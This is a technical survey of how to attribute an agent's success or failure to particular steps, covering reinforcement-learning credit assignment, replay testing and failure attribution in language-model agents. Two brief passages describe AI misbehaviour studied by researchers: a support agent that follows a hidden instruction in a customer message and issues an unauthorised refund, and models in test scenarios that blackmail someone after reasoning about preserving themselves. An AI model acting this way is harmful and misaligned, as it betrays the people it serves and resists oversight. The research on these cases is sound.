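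These spurious contributions cancel out when averaged over many episodes. In the key task, agents that take the right passage produce equal and opposite errors. During training, the errors add noise, which slows learning. In an explanation of a single episode, they don't cancel out, so the muddy turn looks like a cause of success.

The problem is common because most states contain a lot of detail. Camera images, for example, nearly always differ slightly depending on what the agent did. In a test with artificial decision trees, Meulemans and colleagues varied how much a state revealed about earlier actions. When each state revealed every earlier action, crediting states was as noisy as REINFORCE. The noise fell as different actions led to the same states more often.

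In a task with a key and a door, COCOA also continued to perform well as the distance between them increased, while the older hindsight method and the standard methods got worse.

The reward value alone may not be detailed enough to explain an outcome. If a robot receives 1 point for delivering a parcel and 1 point for recharging its battery, an analysis based only on the reward value would mix the causes of the two events. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also describe a version of their method that identifies the object or event that produced the reward.

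Despite its name, COCOA doesn't determine what would have happened in one particular episode. Li and colleagues point out that work on hindsight often uses "counterfactual" for probabilities conditioned on later events. These probabilities are averages over the episodes in which those events occurred.

### Using luck that becomes known later

Some chance events become visible only after a decision, and knowing about them makes the decision easier to judge. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If Alice had expected a 50% chance of winning, she would treat the victory as evidence that she had played well. Once she knows how good Megan is, she can tell that her team was likely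 to win anyway.

Their method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment, compares the return with an expectation that includes such later information, written $\Phi$:

$$\text{credit} = G - V(s, \Phi)$$

$\Phi$ must be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent took it. Megan's ability meets this condition because Alice's play didn't affect it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the credit has the correct average for training and no more variance than it would have without $\Phi$.

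Suppose all of the robot's deliveries with a blocked route need a lift, and the lift is out of order in 40% of them. The robot learns about the lift only after deciding whether to call. When the lift works, 83.3% of these deliveries succeed with a call and 50% without one, so the overall success rates are still 50% with a call and 30% without.

| Result after a call on a blocked route | Credit if the lift is ignored | Credit if the lift is included |
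|---|---|---|
| Lift works, delivery succeeds | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| Lift works, delivery fails | −0.46 | −0.77 |
| Lift is out of order, delivery fails | −0.46 | 0 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Failures the call couldn't have prevented no longer count against it. The average credit is unchanged, but on blocked routes the variance of the return around the expected result falls by more than half.

Adding information that the action affected would ruin the comparison. If $\Phi$ included the robot's weight when it returned to the dock, the expected result would always match the actual one, because the weight shows whether the robot delivered the parcel. Every action would then get zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which someone comes to believe that nothing they do matters.

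The method learns $\Phi$ from the whole episode. One network extracts information that helps predict the return, while another predicts the agent's action from that information. The first network also learns to remove whatever makes the action prediction more accurate than the policy's own probabilities.

They tested this in a version of the earlier task with a key, apples and a door. There are ten apples, and opening the door gives a reward of 1. In the harder version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, and all the apples in an episode have the same value, so the total reward can vary by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

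In a simpler task with noisy rewards, the new method did somewhat worse than the standard one when there was almost no noise. Mesnard and colleagues attribute this to $\Phi$ retaining a little information about the action, so that the method counted some of the agent's own influence as chance. Relaxing the independence requirement made performance much worse.

The method comes closer to a counterfactual for one episode than an ordinary average does, but it holds fixed only the chance events captured by $\Phi$. If the lift worked and the robot failed without calling, the method estimates that a call would have given an 83% chance of success. That estimate doesn't take the failure into account. When it is included, the earlier formula for single-episode counterfactuals puts that chance between 67% and 100%.

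### Sharing credit among several decisions

The advantage measures each decision separately, on the assumption that the agent then continues as usual. Li and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment, instead evaluates the decisions in combination. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

The method starts with a recorded episode and replaces some of its actions with actions from a reference policy. Each set of replaced actions is called a coalition. For a coalition $Z$, let $f(Z)$ be the recorded return minus the return after the replacements. The credit for action $t$ in an episode of $T$ actions is

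$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

The sum runs over all coalitions that don't contain action $t$. Each term in brackets is how much further the return drops when $t$ joins the coalition. The weights average these drops over every possible order of replacing the actions.

The robot's successful episode has only two decisions, so we can calculate the credits by hand. The reference is the robot's own policy, which Li and colleagues also use in training. Their simulation keeps the recorded result whenever the state and action match the log, and otherwise draws a new one. Decisions outside the coalition stay as recorded unless the robot reaches a different state, where it follows its policy.

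| Decisions replaced | Chance of success | Drop from the recorded success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Whether to inspect | 92.8% | 7.2 |
| Whether to call | 86% | 14 |
| Both | 84.4% | 15.6 |

For example, if we replace only the call, the robot calls again 80% of the time and still succeeds. The other 20% of the time, it doesn't call and has a 30% chance of success, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86%.

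Replacing the call first causes a drop of 14 points, and replacing it second causes a drop of 15.6 − 7.2 = 8.4 points. Its credit is the average, 11.2 points. By the same calculation, the decision not to inspect gets (7.2 + 1.6)/2 = 4.4 points. The two credits add up to the total drop of 15.6 points.

The number of coalitions doubles with every extra action, so Li and colleagues sample them in longer episodes. They use each simulated coalition to update the credit of every action in the episode, which greatly reduces the computation.

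They want the credits to meet four requirements:

- An action that didn't affect the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that did affect it gets some credit, positive or negative.
- For equal effects, an action gets more credit if the alternatives that give it those effects are more likely under the reference policy.
- For the same reference policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

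The second requirement can fail. Suppose an agent needs a plug and a socket of the same type and always chooses type 1 for both, while the reference policy always chooses type 2 for both. Replacing only one choice makes the attempt fail, but replacing the other as well makes it succeed again. Each choice therefore contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so its credit is zero. In their proof of this requirement, Li and colleagues overlook that positive and negative terms can cancel.

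### The SkillLuck experiments

Li and colleagues built a task called SkillLuck to test whether a method can separate skill from luck. The agent makes 100 choices between two options. Its first choice takes it to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last choice determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start determines the reward, and no later choice matters. The skill branch is better for an agent that makes the right last choice.

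A good method should give no credit to the last choice on the luck branch and should credit the first choice more on the skill branch. Of the methods Li and colleagues compared, only their own met both conditions. The advantage met only the first. The hindsight method that credits later states failed because both branches end in the same observation.

They then trained agents with each method, using 50 random seeds. Without added reward noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. With noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method was the most successful. REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used training method, both failed.

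In a second task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while passing up a smaller immediate reward. Every method started with a recording of one perfect attempt. The older methods stopped working by 15 steps. The new method still worked on longer sequences, though its performance declined and it failed unless it replayed its most informative past episodes more often.

The results are promising, but all the tasks are small, and Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work. The new method also needs extra simulations to calculate the credits. In the second task, it learned from fewer episodes than the other methods but didn't use fewer simulation steps overall.

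### When an assumption about chance decides the credit

Li and colleagues assume that chance is independent after a changed action. An example in their supplement shows that this assumption can greatly alter the credits. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its return is that number, plus 100 if a coin lands heads. Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the return by 1 on average.

If the coin would have landed the same way after either choice, the credit for choosing 1 is 1 in every episode. If choosing 0 would have meant a new toss, its average return is 50, so the credit for choosing 1 is 101 − 50 = 51 after heads and 1 − 50 = −49 after tails. Li and colleagues state that the effect is 1 with no variation, which requires the same toss for both choices, but their independence assumption requires a new toss.

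The robot's credits change in the same way. In the table, "new luck" follows the independence assumption. "Shared luck" assumes that a delivery that succeeded would also have succeeded whenever its chance of success was at least as high. Both versions sample the route again if the inspection decision changes. All the figures are for a robot that didn't inspect, found the route blocked and called. Deliveries in that situation succeed half the time.

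| Result | Not inspecting, new luck | Not inspecting, shared luck | Calling, new luck | Calling, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +4.4 | −1.6 | +11.2 | +6.4 |
| Failure | −31.6 | −25.6 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Average | −13.6 | −13.6 | +3.2 | +3.2 |

In the successful episode, whether skipping the inspection gets positive credit depends on the assumption about luck. If the counterfactual episode draws new luck, skipping gets positive credit because an inspection could have led to a different route and a new chance of failure. If both episodes share the same luck, skipping can't have helped, since a delivery that succeeded on a blocked route would also have succeeded on a clear one.

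The averages are the same in both versions, so the choice between them does not affect which policy is best. Li and colleagues also prove that their credits preserve the optimal policy, but the proof requires the reference policy to stay the same across the policies being compared. If each policy is its own reference, the total credit averages zero for every policy, so it can't be used to rank them.

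Li and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can run the episode with different actions. For a simple task like the robot's, an analyst can calculate the same credits using probabilities estimated from the log, but cannot tell from the log whether +4.4 or −1.6 is right.

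## Testing a step by replaying the episode from it

In a replay, an analyst returns an agent to an earlier point in an episode, changes the action it took there, and lets it carry on to see how the episode ends. The analyst then doesn't have to infer the effect of that step from a log. Replay works in simulators and for many software agents, because a computer can save and restore their files and messages.

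### The procedure

A replay test of one step goes as follows:

1. Restore the situation just before the step, including anything that affects later events but doesn't appear in the log.
2. Run the original action again and let the agent finish the episode.
3. Restore the same situation, run the reference action, and let the same policy finish the episode.
4. Score every run with the same rule.
5. Repeat this many times and subtract the success rate after the reference action from the success rate after the original action.

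The difference is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect under the conditions given earlier. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses this design for language models that look for information with tools. Both runs in a pair start from the same snapshot. One repeats the original action, and the other takes an independently drawn reference action. The snapshot restores the tools, but the agent sees only what it had seen at that point.

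Changing the scoring rule can reverse the conclusion about whether a step helped. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) scored the same steps of medical question-answering under different rules. The conclusion differed in 48.3% of comparisons, compared with 0.3% when they repeated the same scoring.

### Why the original action has to run again

Replaying only the alternative action and comparing it with the recorded result would halve the number of runs, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose the delivery robot called for help on a blocked route and the delivery failed. The recorded success rate is then zero, while 30% of the replayed runs without a call succeed. Not calling seems to raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by 20. If the recorded delivery had succeeded, the call would seem to add 70 points.

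The recorded result is a single draw from many possible ones. Because people usually investigate failures, comparing alternatives with that result tends to overstate their benefit. Any alternative that ever succeeds looks like an improvement. Even repeating the recorded call for help would appear to improve the result by 50 points.

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), researchers had language models play 30 social-deduction games, then replayed days of those games with one player's speech rewritten. The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they also replayed each day without rewriting for comparison. To reduce noise, both versions reused the model's stored responses up to the first rewritten speech.

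Replay normally draws new chance events, so it measures an average effect from the restored situation onwards. A simulator can instead reuse the random numbers of the original episode, which gives one definite answer about how that episode would have ended. However, that answer depends on how the program uses its random numbers. If a call for help uses one extra number, every later chance event gets a different number from the one it had in the original episode. The programmer's choice of how to use the numbers therefore settles, perhaps by accident, the question that left the earlier answer anywhere between 29% and 71%.

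### How many runs a test needs

If each action gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

On a blocked route, $p_1$ is 0.5 with a call and $p_0$ is 0.3 without one.

| Runs per action | Standard error, in points | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | ±33 |
| 50 | 10 | ±19 |
| 177 | 5 | ±10 |
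| 707 | 3 | ±5 |

With 16 runs per action, the standard error is almost as large as the 20-point effect. In about 9% of such tests, calling would appear harmful, and in another 7% it would appear to make no difference.

Testing all 64 turns of a software-repair episode with 177 runs for each of two actions would take 22,656 runs, although each run covers only the rest of the episode. Screening with 16 runs per action takes fewer runs, but choosing the turns with the largest apparent effects overstates those effects. If none of the 64 turns mattered and the agent succeeded half the time, the largest apparent effect would average about 40 percentage points. The analyst therefore needs to test the selected turns again with fresh runs and report only the new results.

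*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reduces the number of replays by predicting the credit of every step and replaying from only some steps. The replays then correct the predictions, as in a doubly robust estimator, so the average is right even if the predictions are poor. The researchers have to freeze the predictor before they see the replay results. A better predictor removes the variance caused by prediction errors, but the noise in the runs remains.

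### Learning which actions can be random

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, don't test steps separately. They train a second network, the mask, while the agent plays new episodes. At each step, the mask sees the current state and either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. Its training objective is to keep the expected total reward as close as possible to the original:

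$$\min_\theta \,\big|\,\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi)\,\big|$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\bar\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi_\theta$ is the same policy with the mask applied. The mask must also replace at least a fixed share of the actions, since otherwise it could replace none. A step is important if the mask is likely to keep the agent's action there.

Across ten games, the masked agents' rewards differed from the original agents' rewards by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. Cheng and colleagues then repeated EDGE's attack test on the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table gives the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points. The last column shows the better of two methods that rank steps by the agent's estimated values.

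| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Better value-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −85 | −63 | −36 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −36 | −3 | −29 |
| Connect 4 | −35 | −33 | −26 |
| DouDizhu | −30 | 0 | −25 |
| StarCraft II | −83 | −70 | −77 |

StateMask had the largest effect in every game, though its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II was within the variation between runs. The comparison did not include randomly chosen steps. When Liu and colleagues tested their Deep State Identifier, random actions at randomly chosen steps lowered the win rate in Pong by about 55 points.

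Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss steps whose effects cancel out. For the delivery robot's calls, as in the earlier coin-toss test, the loss on blocked routes and the gain on clear ones nearly cancel, so a mask that reversed every decision about calling would almost meet the objective.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by assuming that a random action is no better on average than the agent's own policy in any state. Masking then cannot raise the reward on average, so the network can be trained to maximise the reward plus a small bonus for each replaced action. This took 16.8% less training time and identified important steps about as well. The assumption is false for the robot on clear routes, where it calls too rarely. There the network would increase the reward by reversing the robot's decisions, and would therefore mark them as unimportant.

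RICE continues training from a mix of the important states and ordinary starting states. Cheng and colleagues also restarted training from randomly chosen states that the agent had visited, to allow a comparison that shows what the explanation adds.

| Task | Reward before | After restarts from random states | After restarts from important states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
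| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

For the hopping robot, the two kinds of restart differ by less than the variation between runs, but in the other three tasks the difference is substantial. This is evidence that the chosen states are useful for training, which is not quite the same as evidence that they caused an outcome. Cheng and colleagues note that a state can be critical even if the agent already acts perfectly in it, and practising from such a state achieves little.

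### Finding the last chance to avoid a failure

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies replay to language models that use tools. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The harmful action is issuing the refund, but the agent decided to do so one step earlier.

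The software keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model choose again at that step, and lets the episode continue to the end. It does this many times and compares the failure rate with the recorded failure. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's response, edit the conversation history, or switch to another model.

When the agent chooses again at one step, it also makes all its later choices again. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter, because replaying from it gives the agent another chance at a later decision that does affect the result. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still changes the result by a statistically detectable amount, and calls this step the point of commitment.

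Rerunning the original action would remove the apparent effect of irrelevant steps without any such rule. Suppose the robot on a blocked route first picks a colour for its signal light, which affects nothing, and then decides whether to call for help. The table covers failed deliveries.

| Original choice | Success if the robot chooses again | Gain over the recorded failure | Success if it repeats the original choice | Effect of the original choice |
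|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 46% | 46 points | 46% | 0 |
| Calls for help | 46% | 46 points | 50% | +4 points |
| Doesn't call | 46% | 46 points | 30% | −16 points |

All three choices look equally responsible when compared with the recorded failure. Shah's rule correctly rules out the light, but it identifies the decision about calling as the cause whether or not the robot called. When the robot did call, that decision was the last point at which a new choice could have been followed by success, but it was not a mistake. The problem is smaller in Shah's demonstrations because they use imitation tools with reproducible responses, so chance affects the outcome mainly through the model's own choices. It becomes serious when chance events follow the last decision.

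The rule also depends on the number of runs. If a new choice at some late step rescues 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 runs will be rescued, in which case the blame will move to an earlier step.

Testing steps one at a time gives misleading totals when two mistakes cause a failure only if both occur. Shah constructed an artificial example with two such steps and a third that is irrelevant. Shah states a total effect of 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. Replaying from the first step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, because both mistakes have to recur. Replaying from the second lowers it to 30%. These effects add up to 161 percentage points, although the failure rate can't fall by more than 91.

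Causal Agent Replay therefore also estimates Shapley values, as Li and colleagues' method does. The exact values here are 0.455 for each of the two steps, and the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them and about 0 for the third step. In another artificial case, where one of three steps was decisive, the point-of-commitment rule found the right step. Checks with a known answer can expose a faulty method, but Shah reports no checks on real failures, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

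### Repairing a step

A developer may care less about the average effect of a step than about whether a better version of it would have saved the episode. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a language model for three minimally edited corrections of each step in a failed episode. After each correction, they recompute the later steps. They hold the step responsible if at least one of the three corrections leads to success:

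$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbb{1}\{\text{success after correction } k \text{ of step } i\}$$

This repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The table compares CausalFlow with two methods, Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, that revise an answer without testing individual steps. Each method started from its own failures.

| Task | Failures repaired by CausalFlow | Failures repaired by the better revision method |
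|---|---|---|
| School maths | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Programming | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Web search questions | 21.9% | 17.3% |
| Medical browsing | 44.5% | 6.7% |

In programming, rewriting much of the answer worked better than CausalFlow's smaller edits. In school maths, the log format that CausalFlow needs lowered the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1% with ordinary answers to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

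A successful repair shows that changing the step can be enough to reach the right answer, but the original step may not have been wrong, because a later correction can make up for an earlier mistake. Allowing three attempts also makes a lucky success more likely. On a blocked route, at least one of three runs without a call succeeds 66% of the time, so a test of this kind would often attribute failure to a call that had helped. The definition doesn't include a comparison in which the agent repeats the original step.

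The browsing results are weaker evidence for two further reasons. First, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict how the repaired episodes would end instead of running them. In a manual check of 30 repairs per task, 90.9% of the web search repairs and 86.2% of the medical ones were genuine. Second, the model that proposed the corrections saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate for web search questions fell by 21 percentage points, nearly all of the 21.9% in the main results. Many of those repairs may therefore show only that knowing the answer helps.

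### Comparing messages in a team of agents

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method for teams of language models in which, for example, one model plans a solution and another carries it out. C3 measures the value of a message by comparing it with others that the same model might have written. It keeps everything written before the message fixed, samples several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one.

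The credit for message *j* is its average result minus the average result of the other messages:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat{Q}_k$$

This form applies when each of the *n* messages has the same number of runs. C3 leaves message *j* out of its own comparison so that a good message doesn't raise the standard it is judged against. All the messages share the same context, so the difficulty of the task cancels out.

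A simpler way to estimate an agent's value is to delete its message and see how the outcome changes. Chen and colleagues prove that this can measure something other than the agent's value, because the other agents then receive input they would never normally see. More runs don't remove the resulting bias.

With four runs per message in a team of two, C3's ranking of the alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 separate runs. Two rankings based on 16 runs each correlated at 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A network trained to predict the results from the same runs had a correlation of 0.29. Teams trained with C3's credits solved 82.8% of a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 74.5% for the stronger of two standard methods.

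The credit for a single message can be imprecise even when the rankings are good. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of this credit, and measurements on six teams came within 10% of it. For four alternative messages with four runs each, and a team that succeeds half the time, the formula gives a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Training can average out such errors over thousands of messages, but someone explaining one failure needs many more runs at that message.

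### Resampling sentences of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can treat each sentence as a step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, has the model continue from there repeatedly, and measures how the distribution of answers changes. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty mattered more on average than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. This pattern held for two models, but both were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so it may not hold for others.

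In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled the reasoning of models in test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail. Some models wrote about preserving themselves before they blackmailed someone. These sentences had little effect on the decision, so the stated motive probably did not cause it.

They also compared handwritten replacements for sentences in the reasoning with replacements found by resampling until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired property. The handwritten replacements had smaller and less stable effects. A replay that forces an action the policy would never take may therefore be poor evidence of the agent's normal behaviour, because the agent is responding to an unnatural history.

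Removing a sentence may leave the answer unchanged even if the answer depends on the idea in it, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Similarly, a robot that can call for help at two places in a corridor may succeed just as often after the analyst removes the first call. The analyst would have to block both calls to find out whether help mattered at all.

### Feeding the text back in does not restore the model

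Replaying an episode with a language model usually starts by giving the model the earlier text again. This restores the words but not the exact internal state from which the model continued. A model stores intermediate results for every token as it writes. When it recomputes them from the text, they come out slightly different, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions depends on how the software groups the work. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks and everything after it.

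Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this matters on school maths problems, at tokens where the model's two best options were close. The credit for a token was the success rate after that token minus the success rate after the runner-up. Matteson estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored internal state and then once from the text alone. The difference between the first two estimates shows how much the results vary when nothing changes.

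The table gives the share of estimates whose sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first estimate's. It leaves out tokens with zero credit in all three estimates.

| Model and set-up | Runs after each option | Stored state again | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |
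| Qwen2.5-7B with batch-invariant calculations | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Across all the ordinary set-ups, starting from the text increased disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. On a stricter count, limited to tokens with non-zero credit in the first estimate, the increase was 7 to 21 points. Most changes were from zero to a small positive or negative number, or the reverse. In the first row, only 3.9% of estimates switched between positive and negative.

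These errors seem to cancel out in averages, as the mean shift was −0.011, with a 95% interval that includes zero. But they affect which tokens count as important. Matteson selected the tokens with a credit, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size. Two selections from the stored state had 84% of their combined tokens in common, compared with 68% for one selection from the stored state and one from the text.

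The last row of the table shows that the estimates differed because of how the software grouped the work. With batch-invariant calculations, which give the same result however the work is grouped, all three estimates were identical. Matteson recommends using these calculations where possible and resuming from the stored state otherwise. Matteson and Zhang both recommend that researchers repeat some unchanged runs in every case and report how much the results vary.

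The measurements cover small models and one set of problems. They include only tokens where the choice was close, so the rates don't apply to all tokens. Matteson never compared two estimates that both started from the text. Matteson is also the developer of a tool that saves model states, and discloses this as a possible conflict of interest.

Matteson criticises an earlier version of C3 for assuming that text restores a decision point exactly. The current version claims exactness only apart from sampling noise, which allows for errors that average zero. The claim fails if the restored situation differs systematically from the original, for example because a website has changed since the episode or the robot's battery is weaker. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which describes a replay method for coding agents, also distinguishes between errors that average zero and systematic ones.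 The researchers deliberately replaced some of the replayed outputs with other recorded ones. Performance fell gradually, and using two alternative runs per step instead of one recovered about half a percentage point. But they warn that averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift.

### When the environment can't be restored

Chen and colleagues sort the influences on the rest of an episode into three kinds. A replay can restore recorded influences, such as messages and tool responses, to their old values. It can redraw truly random ones, such as whether a lock jams, from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. The third kind is neither recorded nor redrawn in this way, and replay offers no guarantees when such influences are present.

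A similar situation can often be staged for a physical agent. The staff could block a route in the same way and toss a coin to decide whether the robot calls for help. This gives the average effect of a call on such routes, which is also what most replays measure. The staged routes have to resemble the real ones in anything that affects how much help improves the outcome, such as the size of the obstacle.

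The coin toss can also happen during normal work. If the robot occasionally makes the opposite choice, with a known probability, the weighting methods described earlier can estimate the effect from the new log. Randomizing the choice is reasonable for calls for help but not for actions that could injure someone.

A simulator avoids that risk, but its results may not match what would happen in reality. One check is to start it from many recorded situations, repeat the original actions, and see whether the simulated episodes succeed as often as the real ones did. A simulator that passes this check may still respond incorrectly to actions missing from the log, so it is worth trying some of the alternatives in reality too.

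For software agents, the analyst can answer repeated requests with stored tool responses. This works until the changed action leads to a request that isn't in the log. A language model can generate a plausible response, but the rest of the run then depends on that guess.

If none of this is possible, the analyst has to rely on estimates from the log and the assumptions behind them. Developers can make later failures easier to investigate by saving a snapshot before each high-stakes or irreversible action, along with the agent's memory, the random seeds and the model version.

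## Checking an explanation before relying on it

An explanation that attributes an outcome to one step can sound convincing whether it came from a person, a language model, a predictive score or a set of replays. Researchers check such explanations in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. The order is rough because a measurement can be repeatable but biased.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
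|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | The method picks the steps that people would pick | Whether those steps affected the outcome |
| Recovery of planted causes | The method can find causes of the planted kind | Whether it can find causes that arise naturally |
| Repeatability | The result is not mostly noise | Whether the method measures the right thing |
| Benefit over a random choice of step | On average, changing the chosen step helps more than changing a randomly chosen one | Whether the same holds for other agents and tasks |

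### Agreement with human labels

The best-known human labels for agent failures are in Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 logs in which a team of language-model agents failed to answer a question. An algorithm assembled 126 of the 127 teams, and people designed the other one.

The benchmark calls an error decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to be correct too, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Nobody carried out these interventions, so the labels are informed opinions about what they would have shown. Three experts read the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total, and judged which step met the definition. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until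 they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the labelled steps. They got the best results by showing GPT-4o the log one step at a time and asking whether a mistake had occurred yet. GPT-4o named the right step in 14.2% of cases, averaged over the two kinds of team and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question. Choosing a step at random would score 11.6% on the same average, which is this high because the logs of the algorithm-generated teams have at most ten steps. The models were much better at naming the responsible agent. The best method for that task was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 20.6% for a random choice.

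Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to build a graph of how errors passed from step to step, and a second to follow the graph backwards and check it against the log. The table compares this method with CHIEF, an earlier method that arranges the log as a hierarchy of causes, and with simply giving a model the whole log. None of the models had access to the correct answer.

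| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log in one prompt | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Whole log in one prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement on the algorithm-generated logs comes from the newer model, and the graph adds another 9 points. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to represent steps so that faulty ones stand out, reports 45.4% on the algorithm-generated logs and 33.3% on the hand-built team's logs.

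Small differences in accuracy between these methods are weak evidence that one is better, because the hand-built team has only 58 logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a gain of 3.45 points over CHIEF on those logs, or two logs. CHIEF's accuracy on the same logs was 29.3% with DeepSeek V3.2, but 19.0% when Bakish and colleagues ran its code with Claude Opus 5.

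A more serious criticism is that simple rules can partly predict the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published scores with rules that never read the log. On the hand-built team's logs, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues got at most 8.8% from the three basic methods they tested with GPT-4o, and 13.8% with the reasoning model o1. The newer methods score much higher, so they must use something beyond position.

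Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for decisive steps in 596 failures of a simulated customer-service agent. They counted a step as decisive if it changed the database in a way that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 failures (11.1%) contained one. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, so the label marks where it stopped. In three sets of runs where most failures were of this kind, a rule that always picks the last step matched 67%, 88% and 96% of the labels. The same rule did little better than chance on failures with a decisive step that replay can verify.

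A language-model judge often disagrees with these labels because it applies a different criterion. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judge to name the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of failures and from 5% to 31% on another. Its original answers may have been reasonable under the criterion it was using.

People also disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked every step they thought had contributed. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one annotator. A benchmark that accepts one step per log will therefore reject some defensible answers. Who&When and its successor, presented in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report how often a method comes within a few steps of the label. This is useful for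 someone who plans to read that part of the log anyway, but it doesn't show which of the nearby steps mattered.

### The first wrong step may not be the one that mattered

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't inspect the route, finds it blocked, doesn't call for help and fails. Its first mistake was skipping the inspection, which lowers the chance of success by 14.4 percentage points on average. Not calling for help when the route is blocked lowers it by 20 points. The explanation therefore depends on whether we are looking for the first mistake or the decision with the largest effect.

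If the route had been clear, skipping the inspection would still have been a mistake, but it would not have affected that delivery. An agent can also repair an early mistake, as happened in most of the successful trajectories that Zhao and colleagues examined. Conversely, a sensible action can cause a failure, for example if the agent calls a usually reliable tool and it returns corrupted data.

The definition in Who&When doesn't fully separate these cases, because it assumes the later actions are corrected as well. Suppose an agent mistypes a search at step 2, repeats it correctly at step 3 and deletes the wrong file at step 9. The task succeeds if step 2 and every later action are corrected, so step 2 meets the definition and, as the earliest such error, would get the label. A replay that corrected step 2 and let the agent continue as usual would show no effect, since the agent would still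 tend to delete the file.

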